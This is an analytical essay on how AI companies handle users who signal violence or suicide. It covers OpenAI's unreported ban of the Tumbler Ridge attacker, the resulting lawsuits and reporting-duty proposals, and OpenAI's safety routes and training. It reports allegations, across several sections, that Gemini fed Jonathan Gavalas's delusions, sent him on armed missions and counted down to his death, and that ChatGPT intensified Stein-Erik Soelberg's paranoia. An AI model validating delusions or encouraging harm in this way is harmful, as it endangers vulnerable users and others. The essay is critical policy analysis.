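Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting on 24 February 2026. Two days later Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI. O'Leary (2026) explained that OpenAI had made its criteria for referring accounts to police more flexible because a user might pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025 under the new criteria if it discovered the account today.

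The new rule no longer requires a complete plan but keeps the idea of imminence. If OpenAI would now report this account, it must be either interpreting "imminent" more loosely or drawing different conclusions from the same messages. O'Leary doesn't say which. A reviewer would need to know, because the first change would lead OpenAI to report many people who are months from being dangerous or may never be, while the second would mainly affect people who seem dangerous now but leave out the details.

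O'Leary also made this statement knowing that eight people had died, and it's very hard to reread a mass killer's messages as though the outcome were still open. A fairer test would mix the June 2025 chats with those of other users who had written about gun violence, remove the names, and ask reviewers who didn't recognise the case to apply the new criteria. The results would also show how many other users would have been reported to the police, a figure O'Leary doesn't give.

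O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in the outside experts "several months ago", so it had probably begun to revise the criteria before the attack. If so, it could have reviewed old bans under the new rule and perhaps found this account in time. She doesn't mention such a review. Rechecking old cases whenever the threshold changes would take fairly little work, because the company has already flagged them, but it would have to keep the conversations for longer.

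OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, refer distressed users to local helplines when it knows their location, get better at finding banned users who come back, and periodically reassess the thresholds in its automated systems. The work on returning users may matter most for cases like this one, because a new account gives the company a second chance to assess someone it banned for violent content. Opening a new account proves little by itself, since plenty of banned users just want to use the chatbot again.

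### Would a referral have prevented the attack?

Many people have assumed that eight lives would have been saved if OpenAI had called the police in June 2025. Testing that assumption is easier if we separate what its reviewers could have known at the time from what came out later.

| Information | When it arose | Who had it before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gun violence scenarios in ChatGPT | June 2025 | OpenAI |
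| Mental health visits, and guns temporarily removed from the home | Before the attack | Local police |
| Use of a second ChatGPT account | After the June 2025 ban | Nobody at OpenAI had linked it to the attacker, the company says |
| Messages about committing a mass shooting | From about August 2025, the FBI alleges | The alleged accomplice; the messaging service Discord carried them |

The best argument for a referral, based on the table, is that nothing else could have brought together in June what OpenAI and the police each knew. OpenAI had the violent messages, which the police didn't know about. The police knew about the guns and the police visits, which OpenAI probably didn't know about unless the attacker had mentioned them. Either set of facts alone might look like a troubled teenager, but together they would have worried any threat assessor.

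The table also supports a good argument on the other side. The alleged discussion of the attack began about two months after the ban, so officers who visited in June might have found an unhappy 17- or 18-year-old with violent fantasies but no plan yet.

Police could have acted without proving a crime. They could have gone to the house and asked to talk, although the attacker could have refused. British Columbia's Mental Health Act lets officers take a person to be examined if the person appears to have a mental disorder and is acting in a way likely to endanger themselves or others. Officers can rely on information from someone else, which could include a company. Under Canada's Criminal Code, police can get a warrant to seize a person's guns if there are reasonable grounds to believe that having them is undesirable for the safety of that person or anyone else. Both powers suit a case where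 someone may be a danger to themselves and others, because police don't have to decide whether suicide or murder is the greater danger.

Both also have limits. Violent scenarios typed weeks earlier may not show that someone is acting dangerously now, and a doctor who examined the attacker might have sent her home. After seizing guns, the police have 30 days to ask a court to decide what happens to the guns, and the court can order their return. This is more complicated if the guns belong to someone else in the household. A charge of making threats would have been harder still, because prosecutors must show that the speaker meant to intimidate someone or to be taken seriously, and the attacker had written only to a piece of software.

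Police had already removed guns from this home once, but the removal was temporary. This shows that local officers were willing to act, but it also suggests that a referral in June might have led to another visit and another removal that ended before February.

These doubts compound, so a referral could have been unlikely to prevent the attack even if each step had a reasonable chance of working. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the police had a 90% chance of visiting after a referral, a visit had a 50% chance of leading to treatment or the removal of guns, and those measures had a 40% chance of still protecting people eight months later. The referral would then have had an 18% chance of preventing the attack (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4).

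Even an 18% chance of saving eight lives easily justifies one police visit, but the reviewers didn't know that this account belonged to a future killer. If one in 1,000 accounts with similar messages belonged to one, OpenAI would have to send the police 1,000 reports to save one or two lives on average. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what happens to the other 999 people. Some would be suicidal, and a visit could get them help or make things worse.

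The evidence was much stronger by the autumn, but OpenAI apparently didn't have it. ABC News' *Washington resident conspired with Canadian school shooter before attack, officials say* (2026) reports that authorities allege the accomplice was in contact with the attacker for six months beforehand. The accomplice allegedly sometimes tried to talk her out of it but never told the police. Discord reported the conversation only after the attack. As in many earlier attacks, nobody reported the leakage in time. A report in December from someone who had read those messages would have given the police far more to act on than one from OpenAI in June.

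A referral to the police might have prevented the attack, but probably not on its own. OpenAI still seems to have chosen badly, because the ban did even less. It stopped the company from seeing further activity on that account and didn't bring in anyone who could talk to the attacker or check on the guns.

### The apology and the lawsuits

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in a letter to a local newspaper in April 2026. He wrote that he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the authorities (quoted in Fortune, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police*, 2026).

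Later that month, the families of seven people killed or injured in the attack sued OpenAI and Altman, accusing them of failing to notify the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting. On 2 September another 30 people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed similar complaints in federal court in San Francisco. That brought the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*.

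The September complaints added the allegation that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the safety team's recommendation to contact the RCMP, and that Altman approved this. One complaint makes the claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but can't yet prove directly. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and public relations plays no part in referrals.

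If the plaintiffs are right, who applied OpenAI's threshold may have mattered more than the threshold itself, whereas Kwon's account implies that careful people applied a rule that was too narrow. A court could settle the dispute by examining the company's records, if the cases get that far.

The new lawsuits may not go forward in California. *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, blamed OpenAI for the suits because it had walked away from mediation. Two weeks later OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are, and that they raise local questions about policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

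A dismissal on that ground wouldn't decide whether OpenAI was negligent, but the choice of court and law could affect the answer. California's *Tarasoff* decision established a duty to protect, while Canada's *Smith v. Jones* only permits disclosure. In either place, the plaintiffs would normally have to show that reasonable care by OpenAI would probably have prevented the deaths or injuries. An 18% chance of prevention would fall well short, so both sides will have to argue about what the police would have done.

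British Columbia also sued OpenAI in California. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, announced the lawsuit on 21 September, according to Mall (2026), in *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, reports that the province sued because the company failed to notify the authorities.

### The charge against an alleged accomplice

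On 6 October the FBI arrested a 30-year-old from Bellingham, Washington, on a charge of conspiring to murder people in a foreign country. The investigation began after an online platform gave the RCMP information within days of the attack. Prosecutors allege that the accused gave the attacker money and advice, helped her keep the plan secret, and agreed to share a livestream of the killings. The Canadian Press' *U.S. man charged over alleged role in Tumbler Ridge attack* (2026) reports that the FBI believes the accused had the information and the ability to alert the police.

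A grand jury indicted the accused on 14 October, finding probable cause for prosecutors to pursue the case (The Canadian Press, *U.S. grand jury indicts alleged Tumbler Ridge conspirator James Bryant*, 2026). The allegations remain unproven. A conviction could bring a life sentence. The RCMP has taken more than 90 interview statements, is still analysing material from several digital platforms, and says further charges in Canada are possible.

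The charge doesn't settle whether OpenAI should have reported the account, because it concerns what the accused allegedly knew and did from August onwards, and OpenAI's decision must be judged by what it knew in June. But the case may help OpenAI argue that somebody else had a much better chance to stop the attack, and it may produce a fuller public record of how the plan developed.

### A duty to report, or a duty to publish

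Eby called for national rules on when AI companies must contact the police, and Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, warned that the government would regulate if OpenAI didn't change. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the case shows the risk of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats.

A legal duty to report would stop companies from setting the threshold to suit themselves, but it would be hard to write one that covered this account without covering a huge number of others. If the law required companies to report only stated plans with a target and a date, it might have missed this account. If it covered all violent scenarios, companies would have to report novelists, gamers and angry teenagers.

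In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Michael Geist opposes any lowering of the threshold for reporting users to police. He distinguishes between regulating what a chatbot tells people and requiring a company to monitor what people tell it. He argues that the second encourages surveillance and, if the standard is too low, could expose innocent users to police investigations. He also sees no obvious limit to such a duty, since technology companies handle emails, text messages and online documents, and it could extend to nearly everything people write.

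Geist accepts that, in hindsight, reporting the account would have been better than just banning it. But he would judge OpenAI by its processes and whether it followed them. He would require companies to publish their safety policies, including their standards for contacting the police, and release yearly totals of their disclosures. If the standards proved too strict, the government could develop uniform ones.

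In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a memo to two ministers, Owen and Hayes (2026) share the concern about surveillance but want more than publication. They propose bringing chatbots under a revised online safety law with an independent regulator. Companies would have to disclose how they flag content and when they call the police, assess the risks of violence and self-harm, publish plans to reduce them, and design their products with children in mind. The regulator could penalise companies that didn't comply. Owen and Hayes think OpenAI's worry about sending police to young people's homes was "not entirely unreasonable", but that a company shouldn't decide the matter alone.

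Publication alone probably wouldn't have changed the decision in June 2025, though it might have helped if critics had seen the old threshold beforehand and pointed out that it could miss someone who never mentioned a date. A more certain benefit is that outsiders could use yearly figures to see whether OpenAI's new criteria had led to 50 referrals or 50,000, and could start to ask what happened to the people involved. Companies would have to leave out some details, because an exact list of what triggers a report would also help people avoid one.

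Owen and Hayes have the stronger proposal, because a regulator could inspect those details in private and check individual decisions against the published rule. The regulator could also find out whether reviewers and executives disagree, which is the central dispute in the lawsuits. A narrow duty to report could be added later, once there are figures to base it on, but it would have to specify whose conclusion triggers it. On the plaintiffs' account, a duty triggered by the investigators' view would have required OpenAI to call the RCMP in June 2025, while one that let executives overrule them would have changed nothing.

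## Deaths in which a chatbot is said to have fed the danger

The public doesn't know how ChatGPT answered the Tumbler Ridge attacker, so that dispute is mostly about what OpenAI did with her messages. In two cases from 2025, relatives allege that a chatbot's answers agreed with a user's delusions and added to them, and that this contributed to a suicide in Florida and a murder-suicide in Connecticut.

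### Gavalas v. Google

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old executive at his father's debt-relief business in Florida, died by suicide on 2 October 2025. About two weeks later his father, Joel, found his son's chats with Google's assistant Gemini, which filled 2,000 printed pages. The Wall Street Journal reviewed transcripts for an article that To Vima republished, so the public knows far more about what Gemini said than about what the chatbot said in the Tumbler Ridge case.

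In the transcripts, Gavalas was upset about problems with his wife, and Gemini replied sympathetically. They went on to discuss whether AI could be sentient. Several times Gemini reminded him that it was a language model in a fictional role-play, and at times it tried to end the conversation. NDTV, reporting on the chat logs, counts at least 12 attempts by Gemini to intervene. Gavalas kept steering the conversation back into the story, and Gemini often followed. Near the end, Gemini described his coming death and set a countdown to it. Gavalas repeatedly wrote that he was afraid and worried about what his death would do to his family. Gemini referred him to a suicide hotline a couple of times in the final conversation, although earlier that day it had urged him on.

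Gavalas's father sued Google in a federal court in California on 4 March 2026. The complaint alleges that Gemini convinced Gavalas it was a conscious being that loved him, and sent him on missions to free it from captivity. Three days before his death, he allegedly drove to the cargo area of Miami's airport to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot that was to become the chatbot's body, but no truck came. O'Brien (2026) reports that Gemini had allegedly guided him to stage a "catastrophic accident" and destroy all records and witnesses. According to Beck's *The Rabbit Hole*, Gavalas brought knives and tactical gear and planned to kill the driver and anyone else who saw him.

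Wallman's *Read the lawsuit alleging Google A.I. chatbot coached Florida man to suicide* quotes the complaint, which calls this a "mass casualty attack". The complaint also claims that only luck saved dozens of people, according to IBTimes UK. The reported plan was to ambush one truck, so "dozens" is a guess. Gavalas told Gemini that he had gone there armed, but the chats alone can't confirm it. That would take other evidence, such as phone location records. Even so, a truck driver who happened to stop there could have died.

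Google says that it designed Gemini not to encourage violence or self-harm, that the exchanges were fantasy role-play, and that Gemini referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline "many times". Its motion to dismiss also says that when Gemini tried to end one conversation out of concern for his safety, he replied that it had misinterpreted him. The complaint, as quoted by Fortune (2026), says that "no self-harm detection was triggered" and that no human ever intervened. The transcripts support Google on the referrals, but an assistant can show a hotline number without alerting anyone at the company, so it could also be true that no human intervened.

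The lawsuit has not resolved any of this yet. According to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026), Google argued in a July reply brief that nobody can sue over a "hazard" that consists of words and ideas exchanged with a general-purpose AI model, and that the constitutional right to free speech also protects people's use of such tools. A federal judge rejected a free-speech defence at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, but other trial judges don't have to follow that ruling. A reply is normally the last brief before a judge decides whether to dismiss a case, and the judge doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

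### The 38 flags

According to Lior, the complaint also alleges that Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, and that Google never restricted or suspended it, even after Gavalas uploaded pictures of knives and a tearful video in which he told the chatbot that he loved it. According to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*, the flags related to both self-harm and violence. They averaged about one a day, but Gavalas and Gemini exchanged over 1,000 messages on one day, so most of the conversation probably raised no flag.

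The meaning of a flag at Google is unclear. The complaint calls the flags "sensitive query" markers. A user on one of Google's forums, in a thread called *Gemini conversation records turn into "a sensitive query"*, said that label had appeared on old chats that were only about how to use another Google product. If the complaint refers to the same label, some of the 38 flags may mean very little, but nobody has established that it does. The court could ask Google what triggered the flags, whether anyone received them, and how many other accounts had as many. The comparison with other accounts matters because a novelist writing a thriller might also set off a flag every day.

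Even so, 38 flags are a good reason for one person to review the account. That intrudes on the user's privacy, but much less than a police visit does. A reviewer could have looked at the photos and the video in a few minutes. Flags protect people only if someone acts on them, and the reviewer could have stopped the role-play, arranged for a trained person to contact Gavalas, or called the police if he seemed about to hurt someone.

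Restricting the account might also have done more good here than the ban did in the Tumbler Ridge case. If the family is right that the conversation was a source of the danger, ending it would have removed that source. But Gavalas apparently believed that the chatbot was his captive wife, and he might have experienced a sudden ban as her death or as an attack by her captors. A company that restricts an account like this should therefore have someone contact the user at the same time.

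### The killing of Suzanne Adams

In early August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at the home they shared in Greenwich, Connecticut, according to police (Fortune, 2025). TechBriefly (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that this may be the first documented murder involving a troubled person who had talked extensively with a chatbot.

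Soelberg showed his use of ChatGPT in posts on Instagram and YouTube. These posts are much weaker evidence than the Gavalas transcripts because Soelberg chose what to post, and he had an obvious reason to leave out any replies that didn't support his views.

Adams's estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified her son's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her. Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025) reports that the bank acting as her executor sued in a San Francisco state court on 11 December. The defendants include OpenAI, Sam Altman and Microsoft. Soelberg's own estate filed a separate federal lawsuit against OpenAI on 29 December. *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut*, by the estate's lawyers at Hagens Berman, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him to kill his mother and himself and failed to guide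 him towards professional help. OpenAI said in response to the first lawsuit that it would review the filings and was continuing to improve how ChatGPT handles distress. No court appears to have decided whether the allegations in either case are true.

The mother's estate is suing over a danger to someone else, as in *Tarasoff*, and the son's estate is suing partly over a danger to the user, as in *Bellah*. But Tarasoff's parents claimed that the therapist had failed to protect her, not that he had made Poddar want to kill her, so the court had to find a special relationship. Both estates allege that ChatGPT made Soelberg more dangerous. If they can prove that claim, they may not need to rely on a therapist's duty to protect, because the law generally holds people responsible for dangers they create, with or without a special relationship.

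### How replies could feed a delusion

Suppose a user writes that a neighbour has parked outside for three days to watch them. If the assistant agrees and suggests keeping a record of the car's movements, it has supported the belief and given the user a task. When the user reports the next day that the car left at nine and the assistant calls this suspicious, the belief seems to rest on evidence.

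AI companies train assistants partly on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to like replies that agree with them, so training can make a model too agreeable without anyone intending it. Jay Edelson, the lawyer for Gavalas's father, accuses Google of building an AI that works out what will keep a person engaged, such as telling them they are "the chosen one in a secret war". The parts of the chats that are public fit both explanations, and only Google's records could show which is right.

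The airport trip suggests how a delusion can persist despite contrary evidence. The missing truck should have shown Gavalas that the story was false, but Gemini allegedly told him that the Department of Homeland Security was watching him and that he must abort the mission. When a door code failed two days later, Gemini allegedly gave a similar explanation. Edelson also argues that real addresses made the story more believable, since Gavalas might have realised it was a fantasy if he had found no building there.

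Delusions can lead to violence because someone who believes others are plotting against them may see an attack as self-defence. That person may never type anything like the sample message, and may sound frightened rather than angry or hopeless. If an assistant asks whether they want to hurt anyone, they may honestly say no, so it should also ask what they think they have to do to stay safe and who might be in the way.

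Role-play makes it harder to get through to the user. In a story, an assistant may write things it would otherwise refuse to, and the user may stop treating them as fiction. Reminders that Gemini was a language model may have had little effect on Gavalas because they could fit the plot, in which Gemini's captors might have forced it to say so. A reminder is also easy to dismiss if the assistant returns to the story in its next message. Once a user seems to be in danger, the assistant should leave the role-play and refuse to resume it.

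Long conversations add to the problem. A language model bases each reply on the preceding text. After weeks of role-play, most of that text is in character, so the model is more likely to continue in character despite its safety training. The Online News Association's *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions*, an awards entry for the Journal's reporting, states that the risk of delusions grew as people talked to chatbots for longer, and that the safeguards often failed after prolonged use. But people who are becoming delusional may also talk for longer. Researchers can test the effect of length separately by simulating long conversations.

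Gavalas had switched on Gemini's voice feature, which Google says leads to longer conversations. Researchers in Germany and Denmark, cited in the Journal's article, have suggested that talking aloud may further blur the difference between a chatbot and a person. That is still a theory, though Gavalas did call the voice "way too real".

A friendly tone does not prevent any of this. When Gavalas wrote that he was terrified of dying, Gemini allegedly reassured him about dying. When he said again that he was afraid, it allegedly replied that it was okay to be scared. A crisis counsellor might say that too, but would treat the fear as a sign that part of him wanted to live. His fear and his concern for his family were what 988 counsellors call buffers against suicide. His father could have been another, but Gemini had allegedly told him that his father was a foreign agent.

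### How strong the evidence is

The evidence that Gemini's replies led Gavalas to the airport is fairly strong, if the chats match the complaint. He could hardly have gone to that building to meet that truck without reading about them somewhere, and no other source for the story is known.

The evidence on his suicide is weaker, although the countdown is damning. He was separated from his wife and had just quit his job. His family knew of no mental illness, but a psychotic illness can first appear in adulthood, and one could have led him to believe the story and keep steering Gemini back to it. Gemini's replies could still have made him much worse. If California law applies, his father will generally have to show that they were a substantial factor in the death, but not that they were the only cause.

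The evidence of causation is even weaker in the Connecticut case. The Independent reports that Soelberg had a history of mental health struggles, and people with paranoid delusions killed relatives long before chatbots existed. ChatGPT also has so many users that some will kill a family member each year even if its replies have no effect. The case against OpenAI therefore depends on what ChatGPT wrote to Soelberg. The full chats might show that it singled out his mother, or that it often urged him to get help.

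The similarity between the cases is also weaker evidence than it seems. Edelson represents both Gavalas's father and Adams's estate, so the two complaints may be similar partly because the same lawyer shaped them. To estimate how often an agreeable chatbot makes a delusion worse, researchers would also need chats from people who had equally strange conversations and came to no harm.

### Acting before an explicit message

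Companies can act on individual accounts before that research is done. By 29 September, Gavalas's chats allegedly contained the target, means and time that OpenAI's reviewers once looked for, with Gemini supplying the target and the place. A company that checks only what users write could miss a plan like this, so it should check the assistant's replies too.

They should also look at how a conversation changes over weeks. Gavalas began with a troubled marriage, then came to see the chatbot as his wife, believed in a conspiracy, allegedly armed himself, and turned to suicide when the missions failed. No single early message would have justified a call to the police, but together the messages suggested a growing fixation, and his distress seems to have grown with it. Systems that assess each message separately could miss both the fixation and the distress. A summary carried over from earlier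 chats, like the ones OpenAI keeps for some users, could help reveal them.

Many people enjoy romantic role-play with a chatbot and are in no danger, so the early steps should be mild. When Gavalas began to treat the story as real, the assistant could have stopped playing the part and asked how he was sleeping and whom he had spoken to that week. The photos of knives justified a human review that day, and the reported trip to the airport justified considering a call to the police. At each point, someone at the company needed to be responsible for reading the flag and deciding within hours what to do.

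## ChatGPT's separate routes for self-harm and for violence

OpenAI employs people to review flagged ChatGPT conversations, and their options depend on whom the user seems likely to hurt. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) describes two routes. When the company detected users planning to harm others, a small team reviewed their conversations and could ban the accounts or refer imminent threats to the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, because of the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT. It has since added to both routes, but the sample message, "I'm done, and I'd like some of them to go with me," could still fall under either.

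### The self-harm route

Suppose a user in Ohio writes "I'm done" and then makes clear that they are thinking of suicide. Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to respond supportively and withhold instructions for self-harm. ChatGPT should also refer this user to a crisis line such as 988, or to one such as Samaritans if the user were in the UK. Classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, block replies that go against the model's safety training. In the most serious cases, ChatGPT tells the user to seek emergency help.

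So far nobody else knows. An adult can change that in advance by choosing a trusted contact, an option that OpenAI launched on 7 May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the steps:

1. The user names one adult in the settings, and that person has a week to accept.
2. If automated systems detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also suggests ways for the user to start that conversation themselves.
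3. Specially trained reviewers look at the situation, and OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers also see a serious concern, the contact gets a short email, text message or app notification.

The notification gives the general reason and asks the contact to check in, but doesn't include any of the chat. Telling the user first is good because they can call the contact before OpenAI sends the notification.

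The feature's main weakness is that users must set it up beforehand. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that ChatGPT didn't mention the option to a producer who opened a new account in September. When she asked about it, the assistant first suggested she was thinking of another app. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that ChatGPT may suggest the feature to people who type about suicidal thoughts. The spokesperson also said adoption was "good", but gave no number. The feature didn't yet work in voice conversations, a serious gap because some people in crisis prefer to talk, as Jonathan Gavalas did with Gemini. It also isn't available on accounts provided by an employer or university.

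Suicide prevention experts interviewed by NPR saw some value in the trusted contact feature. Psychologist Ursula Whiteside had run focus groups with people who had been suicidal, and they wanted to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, said that suicidal people often believe they are a burden, so a chatbot's prompt may not persuade them to involve anyone. Both points are reasons to offer the feature to everyone before a crisis, as a doctor's office asks for an emergency contact. An adult without a trusted contact gets only a supportive reply and a phone number.

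A similar arrangement covers teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), reviewers check possible signs of self-harm and alert the parents if they find acute distress. The company expects some false alarms but prefers them to staying silent. It was also working out when to contact the police or emergency services, for example if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and it couldn't reach a parent. That would be an exception to the position it had taken a month earlier.

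OpenAI says in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* that it now automatically moves users it estimates to be under 18 into a separate version with stricter settings. This doesn't link a parent's account, so OpenAI may have no adult to alert for many of these teenagers. The settings may also be too lax. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that Common Sense Media found failures in five key areas.

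### The violence route

The route for violence doesn't require the user to set anything up. In its April 2026 statement, OpenAI says it looks for signs of violence with classifiers, blocklists and reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem before answering. It also uses hash-matching, which recognises copies of known files. A trained reviewer then examines the flagged material, the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find that the user broke the rules or may act violently, or pass the case on for a closer look.

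For a serious violation, OpenAI closes all of the user's accounts and tries to stop them from opening more. The user can appeal. Staff investigate cases with signs of serious real-world harm more deeply, using structured criteria to assess the overall risk. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. It now applies that threshold more flexibly than it did to the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

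The April statement doesn't list the structured criteria, so outsiders can't tell whether suicidal thoughts raise a user's assessed risk, lower it or make no difference. Suicidal thoughts should count for very little on their own, but for more if the user also has a grievance and shows signs of seeing violence as a last resort.

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically if the user seemed fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI may also temporarily pause an account after ChatGPT has ended several chats for this reason. For all users, ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and won't reconstruct how an attacker obtained weapons.

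The company also said it had made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026. That is a little over two a day, or roughly one for every 4.5 million weekly users if ChatGPT still had the 900 million it reported in February. OpenAI is clearly not passing on every violent message. But *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company gave no baseline for comparison, so outsiders can't tell how much difference its revised criteria made. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), an article on an AI news site, adds that the company didn't break the referrals down by place or outcome.

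OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and to update it every six months. It has promised anonymised examples and relevant data. For cases that combine despair and violent ideation, the most useful data would be how many of the people OpenAI referred to the police had also voiced suicidal thoughts, and what happened to them after the police arrived.

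### Which route a combined case takes

OpenAI's later statements don't make clear which route applies when a user talks about both self-harm and violence. The April 2026 statement covers support for self-harm separately from referrals for violence. The Trusted Contact announcement the following month covers only self-harm, and the current help page, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, narrows the scope to suicide. Bot Mutiny's summary of the October announcement mentions no special treatment for suicidal users when ChatGPT ends their chat because of violence.

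Both routes probably apply. OpenAI's rule on police referrals depends on the danger to other people, and none of these statements exempts someone who is also suicidal. The privacy argument from August 2025 would then apply to a user who is a danger only to themselves. The April statement neither repeats nor withdraws that argument, so even this is uncertain.

Two routes that work independently could miss the combined case. In a hypothetical example, one classifier scores messages for suicide, another scores them for violence, and each raises a flag at 0.8. The sample message is vague about both, so it might score 0.6 on each and raise no flag, even though the two signs together are more worrying than either alone. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its systems combine such scores. A reasoning model that reads the whole conversation could avoid the problem if it is instructed to consider both dangers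 together.

If both routes are triggered, they may conflict. A user who keeps returning to the idea of killing a colleague because they see no other way out could count as fixating on violence. ChatGPT might then end the chat when a crisis counsellor would try to keep the person talking. The user could probably start another chat, but not after a pause or a ban.

OpenAI has a good reason to end some of these chats, since a long conversation about violence can strengthen a fixation. But ChatGPT could refuse to discuss the violence further and keep talking about the despair. If OpenAI does close the account of someone who may be suicidal, it should still alert that person's trusted contact, if they have one. The company hasn't said whether a ban stops that alert.

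The alert can be risky, because the trusted contact may be someone the user is thinking of harming. A man might choose his wife as his contact and be furious with her months later. The sample notification on the help page says only that he discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern, and that OpenAI is telling her so she can reach out. She might go to see him alone, without knowing that he had also written about killing her. The killings in *Volk* show that this danger is real.

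Mentioning violence in every alert would be a mistake, because many people would then refuse to name a contact. But the reviewers can read the conversation, so they could check whether the user has expressed anger at the contact or talked about not wanting to leave them behind. If so, the reviewers should hold back the standard notice and treat the contact as a possible victim who may need a warning.

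The help page also tells users that if they don't receive the message about a possible alert, "the conversation will not be sent for human review". This can only apply to Trusted Contact, because OpenAI's staff also read conversations flagged for violence. But someone with both kinds of thoughts who sees no message could reasonably conclude that nobody is reading the conversation. Adding a sentence to the page that limits the statement to Trusted Contact would fix this.

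When a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, both routes can lead to an alert to the parent. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, the parent may receive one about a serious self-harm concern, or if OpenAI bans the teenager's account for conversations about acts of violence. OpenAI added the alert about violence bans in July 2026. A parent who gets both alerts can ask the teenager what is going on and lock up any guns.

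Even these families get a violence alert only after a ban, although OpenAI is working on an alert for pauses. On its help page, OpenAI promises links to support resources with a self-harm alert but not with a violence alert. A parent who has just learned that their child wrote about killing people needs advice at least as much as a parent who gets a self-harm alert, and should also know to ask the child about suicide.

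### How OpenAI trains the replies

ChatGPT's reply to the sample message depends on its training, where OpenAI now keeps the two dangers less separate. In its October 2025 post on sensitive conversations, OpenAI describes written guides, called taxonomies, that set out the features of a type of conversation and of good and bad replies to it. OpenAI has outside experts review its definitions and policies, trains the model, and measures the results again. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal replies, rating the model's replies or advising on the approach.

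In one published example, a frightened user thinks aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT takes the fear seriously but says plainly that no aircraft can do this. It then suggests calming exercises, encourages the user to talk to a professional or a friend, and asks what feels most frightening. Gemini allegedly did the opposite by giving Gavalas explanations that kept his story going.

The October 2025 work covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. A model trained with a guide to suicidal conversations can learn how to answer "I'm done", but it may learn nothing about how to respond when the user hints at harming "some of them". In May 2026 OpenAI reported that it had updated its policies and training for suicide, self-harm and harm to others, with advice from experts in forensic psychology and suicide prevention.

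The training uses safe completions, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. The model learns to be as helpful as it can within safety limits, so it may answer part of a request, or answer only in general terms, instead of refusing everything. Suppose the writer of the sample message next asks what time their old office closes on Fridays. A safe completion would withhold the closing time but still respond to the despair, and could ask why the user wants to know. A flat refusal would also withhold the closing time, but it would leave a person who may be suicidal without support.

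The question about closing time looks harmless if it comes three days later in a new chat. OpenAI addresses this problem with safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. A specially trained model writes these notes. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Mental health experts advised on when to create a note and how long ChatGPT should consider it.

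Since the summaries cover both kinds of danger, a single summary could record that the user felt finished on Monday and wanted colleagues to die too. That would be a real improvement for the combined case. But OpenAI describes the summaries only as context for ChatGPT's replies, and doesn't say whether its human reviewers see them. If they don't, ChatGPT may have a fuller history than the person who decides whether to call the police.

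The notes also have to be accurate. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factuality. If the scale starts at 1, at least 16% of the factuality scores were below 5, and the share would be 66% if every imperfect note scored 4. Most of the errors may be trivial, but a note that attributes a fictional character's plans to the user could make ChatGPT overly cautious with a novelist for weeks, and the novelist might never find out why.

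OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without summaries in everyday chats. This is reassuring for most people, but it doesn't show how ChatGPT treats the few whose summaries are mistaken.

### Prevalence, agreement and improvement

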